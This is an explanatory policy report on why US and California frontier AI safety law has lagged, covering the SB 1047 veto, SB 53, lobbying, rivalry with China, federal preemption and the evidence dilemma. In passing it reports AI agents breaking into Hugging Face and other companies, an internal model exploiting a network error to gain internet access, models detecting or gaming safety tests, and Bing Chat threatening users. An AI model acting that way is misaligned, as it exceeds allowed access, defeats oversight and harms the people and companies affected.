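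Congress now hears more about AI from companies and less from academics and government witnesses. Stanford HAI found that industry's share of witnesses at AI hearings rose from 13% in the 2017–18 Congress to 37% in the current one. The academic share fell from 26% to 15%, and the government share from 35% to 10%. Companies may be the best-informed witnesses, since they now build most frontier models, but legislators then hear from fewer people who could contradict the companies.

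Companies sometimes supply the wording of bills too. Pham and colleagues compared bills with a model text from Workday, which makes HR software, and found several that reused its language, though far fewer in 2025 than in 2024. A model text speeds up drafting, but staff without expertise will have trouble seeing what it leaves out.

The state committees provide the clearest sign that missing knowledge causes delay. Migineishvili and colleagues found that the committees struggled to define AI, and that this vagueness often led them to recommend more deliberation, data collection or committees. Connecticut's committee proposed a permanent advisory committee, and Georgia's urged the legislature to keep updating state law without identifying which laws. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry, so input from companies was not enough to produce precision. Although a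 committee can substitute for legislation, it can also be a step toward it. Migineishvili and colleagues cite research showing that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws on AI.

Carvão and colleagues, however, interviewed members of Congress, staff and industry leaders and found that delay was "not due to a lack of understanding", because briefings, task forces and support agencies had improved members' knowledge. They blamed a lack of urgency, divided opinions and weak political will. But the members and staff had reason to speak well of their own competence, and the industry interviewees complained that regulators lacked expertise. The causes they identified are also compatible with an expertise gap that matters mainly during drafting. One House staffer said that members were "almost afraid to try to push one solution" because any solution could have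 real consequences. Better information would reduce that fear, though it would not make a cautious member act.

Another staffer said that Congress is most comfortable reacting to "a rupture or big problem". Members reacted this way in the autumn of 2026, after that summer's security incidents. Semafor reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, while Representative Ro Khanna called for certification of new models and criminal penalties for companies. The incidents had made the subject urgent, but Congress had not acquired a new technical office or a larger staff, so members proposed rules with much the same expertise as before.

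## Why rules come late: interests, rivalry and divided authority

Legislative procedure stops most bills, but some of the policy lag comes from people who could have acted and decided not to. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the state's first frontier AI safety bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Companies fought bills and spent money on elections, politicians worried about falling behind China, and Washington and the states disputed who should make the rules.

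### California's veto and partial reversal

SB 1047 would have required much more of developers than California's current law. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the later bill, developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down, and adopt reasonable safeguards, subject to outside audits, before releasing it. The bill would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and it would have created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee development. The Attorney General could also have held developers liable for harm from models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

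AI companies disagreed about the bill. Crowell's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open*, a law firm's summary, lists Anthropic and Elon Musk among the supporters. Meta, OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, opposed the bill as a threat to innovation.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, opened by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected to the bill's design. He thought that choosing which models to cover by the money and computation that went into them could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards even to basic functions, whether or not a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted any solution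 to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

Newsom's objections about computation and setting apply equally to SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later. That law also has a compute threshold and applies regardless of the setting in which people use a model. In *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi found the veto hard to reconcile with Newsom's own call for safety protocols, since the bill's main effect would have been to make anyone who spent $100 million on a model write, publish and follow such protocols. The most likely explanation is that Newsom objected more to how much SB 1047 required of developers than to its choice of threshold, though the expert report he commissioned may also have changed his mind.

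In September 2024, the month of the veto, Newsom convened the group that wrote the report. Its members were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom taps the nation’s top experts for groundbreaking AI report* (2025). Li had publicly criticized SB 1047, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, so Newsom had not chosen only supporters of the bill. The group published a draft in March 2025 and the final version that June.

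State Senator Scott Wiener then built SB 53 around the report's recommendations on transparency. The state Senate had passed an early version 37–0 before he added the transparency duties. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the expanded bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless amended. The bill Newsom signed left out the parts of SB 1047 that would have constrained developers most.

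He returned to those parts in 2026. On 18 September he signed *Executive Order N-9-26*, which gave state agencies until 16 November to advise on stronger rules. They were to consider a "kill switch" for frontier models, a wider definition of reportable incidents, and a duty on large developers to admit independent organisations certified by the state to check AI for safety risks. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes the results, which he released on 18 November. In places they go further than the bill he had vetoed.

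| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | Recommendations (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down their models | No such duty | Developers need verified shutdown protocols; the state can order a shutdown in an emergency |
| Outside checking | Audits of safeguards | No such duty | Independent testing throughout training, development and deployment |
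| Safety standards | Reasonable safeguards, with oversight by a new state board | Each developer writes its own framework | The state sets a minimum for all developers |
| Limits on dangerous models | No release if the risk of catastrophe is unreasonable | None | The state can cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own more capable successors |

The reversal is partial because none of the recommendations is law yet, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. He was considering a special session of the legislature when he issued the order, but turning the recommendations into law now falls to his successor, Xavier Becerra. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), Becerra promised to work with legislators from January on standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. "The companies building this technology do not get to grade their own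 safety," he said. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, praised the recommendations but noted that they leave open who would choose and pay the verification organisations.

#### What changed between 2024 and 2026

AI agents had begun to do some of the things SB 1047 was meant to prevent. In the order, Newsom cited apparent attempts to create bioweapons with AI products, and agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. Industry opinion had shifted too. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that a researcher resigned from Anthropic in early September, warning that the technology could "kill all humans". Several industry leaders then endorsed Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown.

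Newsom's view of Washington had changed as well. In 2024 he could point to the US AI Safety Institute, which was writing guidance on national security risks. By 2026 he wrote that federal action was not forthcoming. He was also a likely presidential candidate in 2028, and the public was worried about AI. *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

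Newsom says he asked for evidence in 2024 and acted when it arrived. The timing fits a response to public alarm at least as well. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but the order came in September, the same month as the resignation and the calls for a slowdown. These events came too close together to separate their effects. Whatever prompted the order, California's legislative procedure was the same in 2026 as in 2024.

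### Company money

The effect of lobbying on a bill is hard to isolate. Trade groups opposed SB 53 in the summer of 2025, and legislators later removed its audit requirement. But the Assembly committee had already proposed delaying audits until 2030 because there were too few AI auditors. Either that shortage or pressure from companies would have led legislators to the same amendment.

Election spending is easier to follow. Most of it goes through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterms, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a total of $250 million, but about $170 million of that came from cryptocurrency super PACs.

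Even the $79 million overstates what the industry spent against regulation, because it includes money from both sides. Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another major donor. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

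The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a frontier AI law, and ran for Congress in 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future did no better in November. It spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Most of its other general-election money went to safe seats. The network had launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, but *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) found that by mid-October it had spent only $28.4 million and had just over $20 million left. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after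 OpenAI's staff protested.

The results are weak evidence about what voters think of AI law. Democrats won heavily across the country, and Stan reports that most Republicans lost whichever AI network had backed them. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote. That poll and the one on human extinction suggest why a small group of donors could matter. Many voters were worried, but few would punish a legislator for doing nothing, whereas a super PAC could spend millions against one who acted.

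That threat works only if legislators believe it. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects members of Congress to fear the industry's super PACs less after November. Hashim favours strong regulation, but White reached a similar view of the cryptocurrency super PACs, whose influence in Congress rested largely on their reputation for winning.

This money can explain only the later part of the delay. Leading the Future did not exist when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, or during the two years after ChatGPT's release in which Congress passed no frontier AI law. California, New York and Illinois all enacted their laws after the group launched. At most, the super PACs made Congress more cautious from late 2025.

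Companies that support regulation have interests too. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a group of critics, including the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, signed a statement in November 2026 accusing Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". A leading developer can benefit from rules that smaller rivals struggle to meet. Drafters should therefore check who would bear the burden of a duty, even when a company volunteers for it.

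### Fear of falling behind

A developer that slows down alone may lose customers, staff and investment to one that doesn't. Some Anthropic employees asked in 2026 whether the company should stop training better models even without a promise from its competitors. Amodei rejected the idea and told staff that Anthropic could pace itself without "shooting itself in the foot", according to a *New York Times* article that Hashim and colleagues quote.

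This rivalry explains why voluntary restraint is fragile, but it does not explain well why there is no law. If every developer in a country has to run the same safety test, none falls behind the others by running it. Competition therefore gives companies a reason to want a common rule, and by September 2026 the leaders of all the major AI companies were asking Congress for one.

The same reasoning fails when a competitor is outside the law's reach, which is why China features so heavily in the American debate. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves and should slow down if they wanted to, but that the United States would lose its "edge to China" under a moratorium (quoted in Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). President Donald Trump made a similar argument: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

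The argument assumes that the rule would slow American developers noticeably, that China would not slow down too, and that a smaller American lead would be worse than the risk the rule prevents. The first assumption is plausible for a moratorium, which Johnson was arguing against. It is much less plausible for a law like SB 53, since the leading companies were already writing the frameworks it requires. Fear of China therefore explains the lack of strict limits better than it explains the lack of any federal law.

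The second assumption is also less certain than it sounds. In September, Trump wrote that China's president had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But China has had binding rules on public chatbots since 2023. These rules show that a government can regulate AI companies while still racing to develop AI, though they mostly concern content and so do not show that China would accept limits on frontier training.

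*Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety* (Reddy, 2026), a commentary from the Indian think tank Takshashila, treats rivalry and lobbying as parts of one cycle. Insecurity leads governments to fund AI, the funding makes AI more capable, and greater capability makes rival governments feel less secure. Public demand for oversight could slow this cycle, but harms appear late, and companies' capacity to lobby grows with investment. Reddy diagrams possible causes without measuring them, but the commentary is still useful because it explains how a structural delay, the slow appearance of harm, gives interested companies more time to organize.

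### Washington against the states

Congress could end the dispute over who regulates frontier developers by preempting state laws. Republicans in Congress and the White House, with some Democratic help, have repeatedly tried to do so since 2025.

| Date | Attempt | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in Trump's budget bill | Passed the House; the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
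| November–December 2025 | Plan to add preemption to the annual defence bill | Republican leaders dropped it |
| December 2025 | Executive order creating a task force to sue states over their AI laws | Repealed no state law |
| March 2026 | White House proposal for Congress to preempt state AI laws | Not enacted |
| 4 June 2026 | Draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, with three years of preemption | Led to the FRONTIER Act |
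| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, also with three years of preemption | In House committees |
| 19 November 2026 | Trahan's outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with a federal "floor" | No vote |

Attempts to preempt state AI laws became narrower over time. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked these laws for a decade without putting federal safety rules in their place. The June 2026 draft would have preempted only state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, and left states free to regulate how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have moved the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws to the federal level, while letting state attorneys general keep the power to enforce them. The federal floor in the November outline is a minimum that states can exceed, so it would give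 the opponents of preemption much of what they wanted.

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had objected that the June draft turned the existing minimum standards into a maximum. Companies would have had one set of rules, but states could not have strengthened them if a new hazard appeared. Carson's group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan, a Democrat, to oppose any ban on state AI laws.

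The dispute has probably delayed federal law more than state law. Federal threats to state AI laws did not stop California or New York. Newsom signed SB 53 three months after the Senate rejected the moratorium, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's December order. But in Congress, preemption divides people who otherwise agree on safety rules. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposes preempting the states if the federal standard is too weak, while companies want a national standard partly because it would preempt the states. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so either group can block the other's preferred version.

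Divided authority can also speed up lawmaking. Newsom cited Congress's inaction as a reason for California to act, and *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he promoted the November recommendations in Washington as a blueprint for state legislation. If Congress alone could regulate frontier developers, the United States would still have no frontier safety law.

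### Restraint as a deliberate policy

Many opponents of new rules would reject the word "lag", since it implies that a rule was due. They would say that governments considered regulation and reasonably decided against it. Newsom held a moderate version of this position when he issued his veto, since he accepted the danger but wanted better evidence about the remedy. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican who disagreed with Trump that the danger was a "hoax", wanted the industry to develop its own rules first, some of which Congress could then write into law.

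Johnson and Trump went further. Johnson thought warnings of human extinction were overstated and that Congress should "not smother American innovation". Trump argued no new law was needed: "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" He had some grounds, since his administration had used export controls against Anthropic's models in June, within days of a release.

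A reasoned policy of restraint should include some idea of what would end it. Newsom named a condition in 2024 and changed course after events that arguably met it. Johnson and Trump named none in September 2026, and their main claim, that the danger was exaggerated, was harder to defend after the summer's cyberattacks. Even so, in October the White House created the Super Intelligence Force, which commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models and began work on incident reporting.

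### How much of the delay was chosen

The delay is easiest to measure in California. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 34 months after ChatGPT's release and 12 months after he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047. His veto therefore accounts for up to about a third of the state's delay in enacting a law. The delay is longer for shutdown powers and mandatory audits, since California still lacks both more than two years after the veto.

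In Congress, choice and procedure are harder to separate, since party leaders use procedure to carry out their choices. Johnson signalled in September that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess. Senator John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, pointed to a tight timetable and other priorities. A bill that stalls because leaders chose not to advance it looks the same in the legislative record as one that Congress had no time to consider, so counts of stalled bills cannot show that procedure caused the delay.

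Congress used the same procedures to pass its first major gun safety law in decades just a month after the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. Solender observes that members of the two parties now cooperate mostly after crises. The comparison with AI is limited, because the gun law drew on proposals that members had argued over for years, while drafters of AI laws still lack settled tests and standards. Missing knowledge is a good reason to make a law narrow or easy to revise, but it doesn't explain why leaders held no vote on even a modest disclosure bill.

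The midterms changed who makes these choices. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act early in 2027, with mandatory testing and narrower preemption. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) are more cautious in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, because the Democrats who won agree on little about AI. The election-night projections Hashim used give Democrats up to 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. Overriding a veto takes 67 and 290 if every member votes, so Trump could block a federal bill by vetoing it, as Newsom did with SB 1047, unless many Republicans vote with the Democrats.

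## Deciding whether to act before the evidence is complete

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because he wanted better evidence before California imposed strict rules. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. As with Collingridge's dilemma, legislators face a risk whenever they act. Those who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

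*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that Congress acted too early in 1992 when it passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping. The personal computer made the act mostly obsolete almost at once. The paper argues that California's SB 1047 would have aged just as badly, because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. California would have needed a new bill to change that threshold. In January 2025, four months after SB 1047 was vetoed, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a leading reasoning model, R1, and the final training run of its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million.

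Governments have also acted too late. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites tobacco, acid rain, ozone depletion and climate change. In each case, companies insisted that the evidence was incomplete, which delayed regulation until long after the public needed it.

Waiting does not guarantee better evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues found that reliable testing before release had become harder because models more often detect tests or exploit loopholes in them. A reassuring result today may therefore be weaker evidence of safety than the same result was a few years ago.

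### The case for acting early

Twenty-five researchers, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, argued for early action in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which *Science* published in May 2024. They thought that AI could outperform people in many critical fields within the current decade or the next. They also thought that people might irreversibly lose control of autonomous systems, in which case governments could not learn from the first disaster. They doubted that governments could quickly build the expertise to test such systems. They therefore concluded that "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation".

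The case for preparing before the evidence is complete supports some of Bengio, Hinton and colleagues' proposals better than others. They wanted governments to collect information at once and to be ready to license or halt development later. If a government sets up a testing office and never needs it, the public loses the office's budget. An unnecessary licensing system could also keep useful products off the market for years. Their premises make a strong case for collecting information, but actually halting development would need further evidence about a particular danger.

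Events have since supported part of their forecast. They listed breaking into computer systems among the capabilities auditors should look for, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But people discovered and stopped the break-in, so it was not an irreversible loss of control. It also does not show that the proposed rules would have prevented it.

#### Rules that wait for a trigger

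To deal with uncertainty about timing, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues proposed requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. *Position*, the 2026 ICML paper, proposes a similar idea called "preemptive enactment", which is unrelated to federal preemption of state law. It argues that because Congress is too slow to write a law after a danger appears, Congress should pass one beforehand with a threshold built in.

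For this to work, legislators would have to find it easier to agree on a duty that does not yet bind anyone. That is plausible, but Khan and colleagues' study of stalled bills did not compare bills with and without triggers. The threshold would also have to be measurable, and AI would have to cross it early enough for the duty to prevent harm. Measurement is the hardest part, since a model that can detect a test could cross the threshold undetected. A drafter who uses a trigger should therefore specify who measures it and what happens when the result is uncertain.

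#### A deadline and its aftermath

In late 2024, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote in *Time's Up for AI Policy* that companies would almost certainly build and deploy AI within a few years that exceeds human performance in nearly every cognitive domain. He wanted comprehensive regulation in the United States by the end of 2025. He also assumes that companies in a hurry will cut corners even when a safe method exists, so commercial self-interest alone won't be enough to ensure safety.

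Congress missed the deadline, and in 2026 Brundage's *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy* argued that the best remaining hope was to remove 80% of the risk with 20% of the effort that slower progress would have allowed. He would concentrate on the worst risks and the leading developers, making sure the seventh most capable company is safe before worrying about the 70th.

Brundage did not predict a catastrophe for 2025, so the absence of one does not refute him. A fairer test is whether the delay made later regulation harder, and the shortage of auditors suggests that it did. Brundage says there are too few qualified auditors to check hundreds of AI companies, and that an earlier legal requirement would have created the demand to train more. California's Assembly committee gave this shortage as a reason to postpone audits, but if auditors train only once the law requires audits, postponing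 them prolongs the shortage. Brundage has an interest in that demand because his organisation, AVERI, promotes AI auditing, but the point about lead times holds regardless.

#### How demands for evidence can cause delay

Casper and colleagues argue that requiring strong evidence before acting can keep that evidence from appearing. Developers choose which of their evidence to publish. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down dangers in documents that an opponent could use in court, so a developer may be legally safer if its engineers never make a record, unless the law requires one.

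A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart in 1986, and those successes made engineers more willing to ignore warnings.

Casper and colleagues add that industries have demanded evidence as a tactic to delay regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 in 2024 said much the same about AI. The similar language doesn't show that they were also using it to delay regulation. By 1965 researchers had strong data linking smoking to cancer, whereas the case for catastrophic AI risk in 2024 still rested largely on forecasts and laboratory tests. A better way to judge a demand for evidence is to ask what evidence would be enough, and whether the person making the demand supports efforts to collect it.

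Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li co-wrote a 2024 article calling for strong evidence before governments make hard-to-reverse commitments on AI. Casper and colleagues criticize the article because five of its 17 authors, including Li, had company ties that it did not list. But Bommasani and Li also helped write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which accepts predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as observed harm. Under that definition, a legislature can require good evidence and still act before people are harmed.

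### The case for waiting or for lighter rules

In April 2025, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, asked Congress for a temporary ban on certain new AI rules, including state rules on frontier models (Thierer, 2025, *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*). He assumed that existing law on consumer protection, civil rights and product recalls would deal with harms during the ban, and that legislators would use the time to learn which problems needed new rules. He also expected early regulation to hurt small companies most, since large ones can afford the lawyers to follow different rules in 50 states.

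Thierer's precedents raise doubts about how temporary such a pause would be. Congress passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act in 1998 and made it permanent in 2016. A 2004 limit on regulating commercial human spaceflight has been extended to 2028. Both may have been good policy, but they show that a decision to wait can become as entrenched as a rule. Existing law, which mostly acts after harm has occurred, is also weakest against catastrophic risk.

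The cost to new companies depends on whom a law covers. SB 53 places little burden on startups because its heavier duties apply only to large developers, so Thierer's objection has more force against broad laws such as Colorado's AI Act. Costs may also fall, since O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect future AI systems to do many compliance tasks cheaply and without human help. That forecast helps answer the objection about cost, but it is also an argument for postponing the most expensive duties until compliance is cheaper.

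#### Regulating applications

Another way to keep rules light is to regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves. A medical regulator would oversee medical uses, for example, and a financial regulator would oversee lending. Ben Lorica, who writes the newsletter *Gradient Flow*, favors this approach by default and thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely. The approach assumes that harm arises in use and that each industry's regulator understands that industry better than a general AI regulator would.

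A model can cause trouble during training, before any industry or customer uses it. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that exploited a network error in September to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused some training while it improved its safeguards. Despite his default position, Lorica would support requirements for secure training, monitoring for unauthorized activity by agents, and reports of serious incidents involving internal models. His position suggests that someone can doubt the worst forecasts and still want some rules for developers.

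#### Resilience instead of prevention

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, want governments to concentrate on resilience, society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, and defended it in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They doubt that governments can limit dangerous capabilities to a few actors, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. They argue that if a restriction delays the spread of these capabilities by a few months at most, the urgent task is to prepare for when it fails.

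They also assume that defenders can block an attack at later steps. Someone making a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials whether or not the attacker used AI. In cybersecurity, tools that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders have used them to make software safer.

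Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect resilience to improve by itself. They accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended and that the US government has done little to help, so resilience has lagged too. Brundage, a leading advocate of early regulation, counts cuts to public health and slow progress on fixing open-source software among the country's losses in 2025, so he wants the same defences.

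Their critics think AI is less like earlier technologies. The journalist Derek Thompson, whose essay prompted the 2026 reply, argued that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its developers don't anticipate, which could justify blocking a release. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. How fast AI spreads matters less for misuse because, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, an attacker doesn't have to wait for businesses to adopt it. Their case on misuse therefore depends mainly on whether defenders can keep up with attackers.

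Kapoor and Narayanan also object that limits on releases burden companies for what criminals do with their products. This objection is fair for misuse, but it does not apply to the break-in at Hugging Face, where no outside criminal was directing OpenAI's agents. A rule about how a developer contains its own agents puts the burden on the company responsible.

### Laws that produce evidence

Much of the disagreement is about rules that limit what developers may build or release. Casper and colleagues call these "substantive" rules and distinguish them from "process" rules, which govern how developers work. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because those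 rules make developers produce the missing evidence.

They list 15 such measures, including registering frontier models with the government, reporting risk assessments and incidents, and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had nine fully in place and the United States had one, a government AI institute. California has since adopted several through SB 53.

People who disagree about catastrophic risk often agree about these measures. Narayanan and Kapoor call transparency "unconditionally helpful" for reducing risk, and would count the evidence a policy produces among its benefits. Some companies now go further. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, committed OpenAI to working with Congress on mandatory national safety requirements and asked for "meaningful action over policy perfection". General support like this doesn't show that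 any particular rule is strict enough.

Winter and Bullock, both of LawAI, offer the fullest version of this middle position. They want governments to avoid restrictive rules for now while spending heavily on the ability to write and enforce good ones later. Their argument has four assumptions:

- AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and could do so within ten years.
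- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to manage them.
- A technology with major military uses will need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

In Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy*, the policy writer Dean Ball guesses that transformative AI systems will first appear between 2029 and 2035, but he would not be surprised by a much earlier or later date. If officials need several years to hire experts and learn to test models, they have to start before anyone can narrow that range.

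A reporting law builds this capacity in stages. Developers send an agency their test results and security measures, and its staff learn to interpret them. The staff can then tell legislators which dangers are growing and which precautions work, so any later restriction can be narrower. Reporting would take companies little work. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden, and later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

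Some critics say such laws do too little. The AI Now Institute's *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* warns that weak regulation can legitimize business as usual, especially if a federal disclosure law stops states from going further. Brundage similarly complains that a company can comply with SB 53 by publishing a poor safety policy. A disclosure law produces useful evidence only if someone can check what companies disclose.

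A libertarian might fear that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Bullock (2026) concedes that he can't rule this out. He and Winter rely on elected officials to supervise the agencies, and they leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals because a government could abuse them.

Winter and Bullock's plan also leaves open when the government should start to restrict developers. They say it should do so if the need becomes clear, but people will also disagree about whether it has, so the evidence dilemma will return later. Legislators can limit this problem through planned adaptation, by stating in the law which findings would lead to a stricter rule.

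### An illustrative cost-benefit calculation

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose an AI disaster would cause $1,000 billion of harm and has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is then $10 billion a year. A proposed rule would cost $1 billion a year, plus a single $1 billion for lock-in, the cost of being stuck with parts of the rule that turn out to be wrong. Over two years the rule costs $3 billion, and its net benefit is:

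(years × yearly chance × harm × share of risk removed) − (years × yearly cost + lock-in)

A rule that removes 20% of the risk saves $4 billion over two years, which is $1 billion more than it costs. If it removes only 10%, it saves $2 billion, which is $1 billion less than it costs. The rule breaks even at 15%.

With the other figures fixed, the answer depends on the share of the risk that the rule removes. People can reasonably dispute that share because nobody has observed such disasters with and without the rule. At the break-even point, the rule lowers the yearly chance of disaster from 1% to 0.85%, a difference that would take many centuries of records to detect. Analysts have to estimate the share from indirect evidence, such as whether developers would comply and how often a required test would catch a dangerous model. Narayanan and Kapoor think some restrictions would make catastrophe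 more likely, in which case the share would be negative.

The yearly chance of disaster is just as uncertain, and changing the estimate can matter even more. The table shows the rule's net benefit over two years at three probabilities.

| Yearly chance of disaster | Rule removes 10% of the risk | Rule removes 20% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −$2.8 billion | −$2.6 billion |
| 1% | −$1 billion | +$1 billion |
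| 10% | +$17 billion | +$37 billion |

If the risk were 0.1%, the rule would fail even if it removed all of the risk, but at 10% it would pass by removing only 1.5% of it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the general point that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough, and notes that opinions vary on the probability of losing control of AI.

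Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI policy. An insurer can price car insurance from past accidents, but forecasters have no comparable record of AI catastrophes, and their estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the calculation cannot establish whether the rule is worthwhile. It can still show that, in this example, a legislator who votes for the rule has to believe it lowers the yearly chance of disaster by at least 0.15 percentage points. A legislator who votes without doing the calculation is still taking a position on whether the reduction is that large.

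Winter and Bullock argue that governments should fund almost any promising preparation, because even a 5% chance of some benefit would be worth a thousand times the cost. With this example's figures, a measure that has a 5% chance of removing 20% of the risk is worth only $100 million a year. Their claim therefore requires a harm far greater than $1,000 billion, or one far more likely than the example assumes. A reporting rule is easier to justify, because if it cost $10 million a year and caused no lock-in, it would break even by removing 0.1% of the risk.

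The example also shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose legislators think the rule is equally likely to remove 10% or 20% of the risk, and a study would settle the question in one year. If the answer is 10%, waiting saves them the $1 billion lock-in cost. If it is 20%, they lose a year of protection worth $2 billion but save $1 billion in running costs, for a net loss of $1 billion. Because the two answers are equally likely, the expected gain and loss cancel. Waiting is therefore better than acting at once if the study takes less than a year, and worse if it takes longer. Anyone who proposes to wait for evidence should be able to say who is collecting it and when it will arrive.

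## Choosing which developers and models the law covers

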